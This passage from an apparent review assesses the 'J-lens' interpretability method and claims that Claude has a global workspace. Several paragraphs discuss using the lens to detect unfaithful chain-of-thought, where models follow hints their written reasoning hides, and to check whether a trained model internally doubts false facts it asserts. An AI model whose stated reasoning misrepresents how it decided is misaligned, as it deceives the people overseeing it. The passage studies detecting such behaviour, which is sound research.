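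Such examples don't show how often the lens is wrong. A forum commenter tested that on Qwen2.5-7B, using questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The task was to detect whether the model had followed the hint, using only cases where its written reasoning didn't mention the hint. On 282 new examples, the J-lens scored 0.746, where guessing would score 0.5. A classifier that only counted words in the transcript scored 0.690, and the difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance. On control examples with nothing to detect, the lens scored 0.591. The commenter called this chance, but the reported interval (0.532 to 0.659) doesn't include 0.5, so some of the 0.746 may come from irrelevant cues.

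*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) later had better results on a similar problem. It used a classifier trained on J-lens readings to detect written reasoning that misrepresents how the model reached its answer. Across five datasets, the classifier's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) averaged 0.749 for Qwen3 and 0.737 for Llama 3.1, compared with 0.655 and 0.644 for the best rival methods.

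This comparison doesn't show how much the J-lens contributed. The classifier used readings from many layers and several stages of the reasoning, while the baseline probes each used the activation at a single token. A probe on raw activations from the same layers and stages would be a fairer baseline. The classifier's lead over the best baseline on each dataset is also smaller, at about three points on two of the Qwen3 datasets and one point on a third.

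The J-lens has also become a research tool. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to treat everything in a certain part of its prompt as true. The trained model might answer as if a false fact were true while still representing it as false, so they measured how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the J-lens while it answered. These words appeared much less often in the trained model than in the original when each was given a false fact. The comparison with the original model makes this a sensible use of the lens, but it can't rule out that the trained model represents the falsehood in a form the lens misses.

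### Is it a global workspace?

Global workspace theory holds that the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to all of them. This concerns what philosophers call access consciousness, the availability of information for report, reasoning and control of action. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on the separate question of whether the system feels anything.

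Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They see parallels in the J-space's limited capacity, its role in reasoning and how widely the rest of the network uses it. They also see large differences. The brain keeps information active through loops, while a transformer makes a single pass through its layers for each token, and Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations. Dehaene and Naccache have an obvious interest in their theory's success, but they propose tests that it could fail. In one, the first word of a sequence determines the last, with a varying number of distracting words in between. Preliminary results suggest that removing the J-space hurts Claude's prediction of the last word only when distracting words separate it from the first.

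Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, separate three claims that people tend to confuse when they use the phrase "global workspace". They find strong evidence that Claude has a privileged set of representations. They see signs, but not proof, that these form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. The full theory also requires specialised modules that all receive the same broadcast, and the paper doesn't show that Claude has them.

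They also warn that some of the evidence for broadcasting may be an artifact of the method. Gurnee and colleagues found that the MLPs in the middle layers amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. But the J-lens selects directions for their effect on the output, so we should expect large effects inside the model too, even if each direction works through a different route.

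In one experiment, removing part of the J-space made Claude describe its own experience in flatter, more mechanical language. It had the same effect when Claude described the experience of a person waiting for bad news. The ablation therefore seems to affect how Claude writes about experience in general, and provides little evidence about whether Claude has any.

### A verdict on each claim

The result makes a substantive new contribution: evidence that report and multi-step reasoning mostly depend on a small, identifiable component of a concept's representation, while other tasks don't need it. There was already good evidence that intermediate steps exist. The main weakness is that the best evidence comes from Claude, which outsiders can't examine. Reproducing this difference between tasks in a strong open model, with questions hard enough to need an intermediate step, would help most. If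 swapping the answer still worked better than swapping the intermediate step, the claim would look much less general.

As a method, the J-lens is a useful incremental improvement on the logit lens. The R-lens and J++-lens already do better on several tests, so the J-lens may not stay the best choice for long. A lens that reliably read the first third of the model, and whose readings there predicted the effects of interventions, would be a larger advance.

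The practical claim is promising but unproven. The J-lens seems good at suggesting explanations an investigator wouldn't have thought of, but there is little evidence yet that it can confirm them. A convincing test would give some auditors the lens and others only the transcript and a capable model to read it, then count the real problems and false leads each group reports.

The comparison with a global workspace has led to useful experiments, including tests of which tasks Claude can do without the J-space, but the evidence does not fully support it as a description of Claude. The case for it would be considerably stronger if researchers found a common mechanism that determines what enters the J-space. If arithmetic, rhyme and recall turned out to use separate mechanisms that only happen to involve words, "privileged set" would be the better name.
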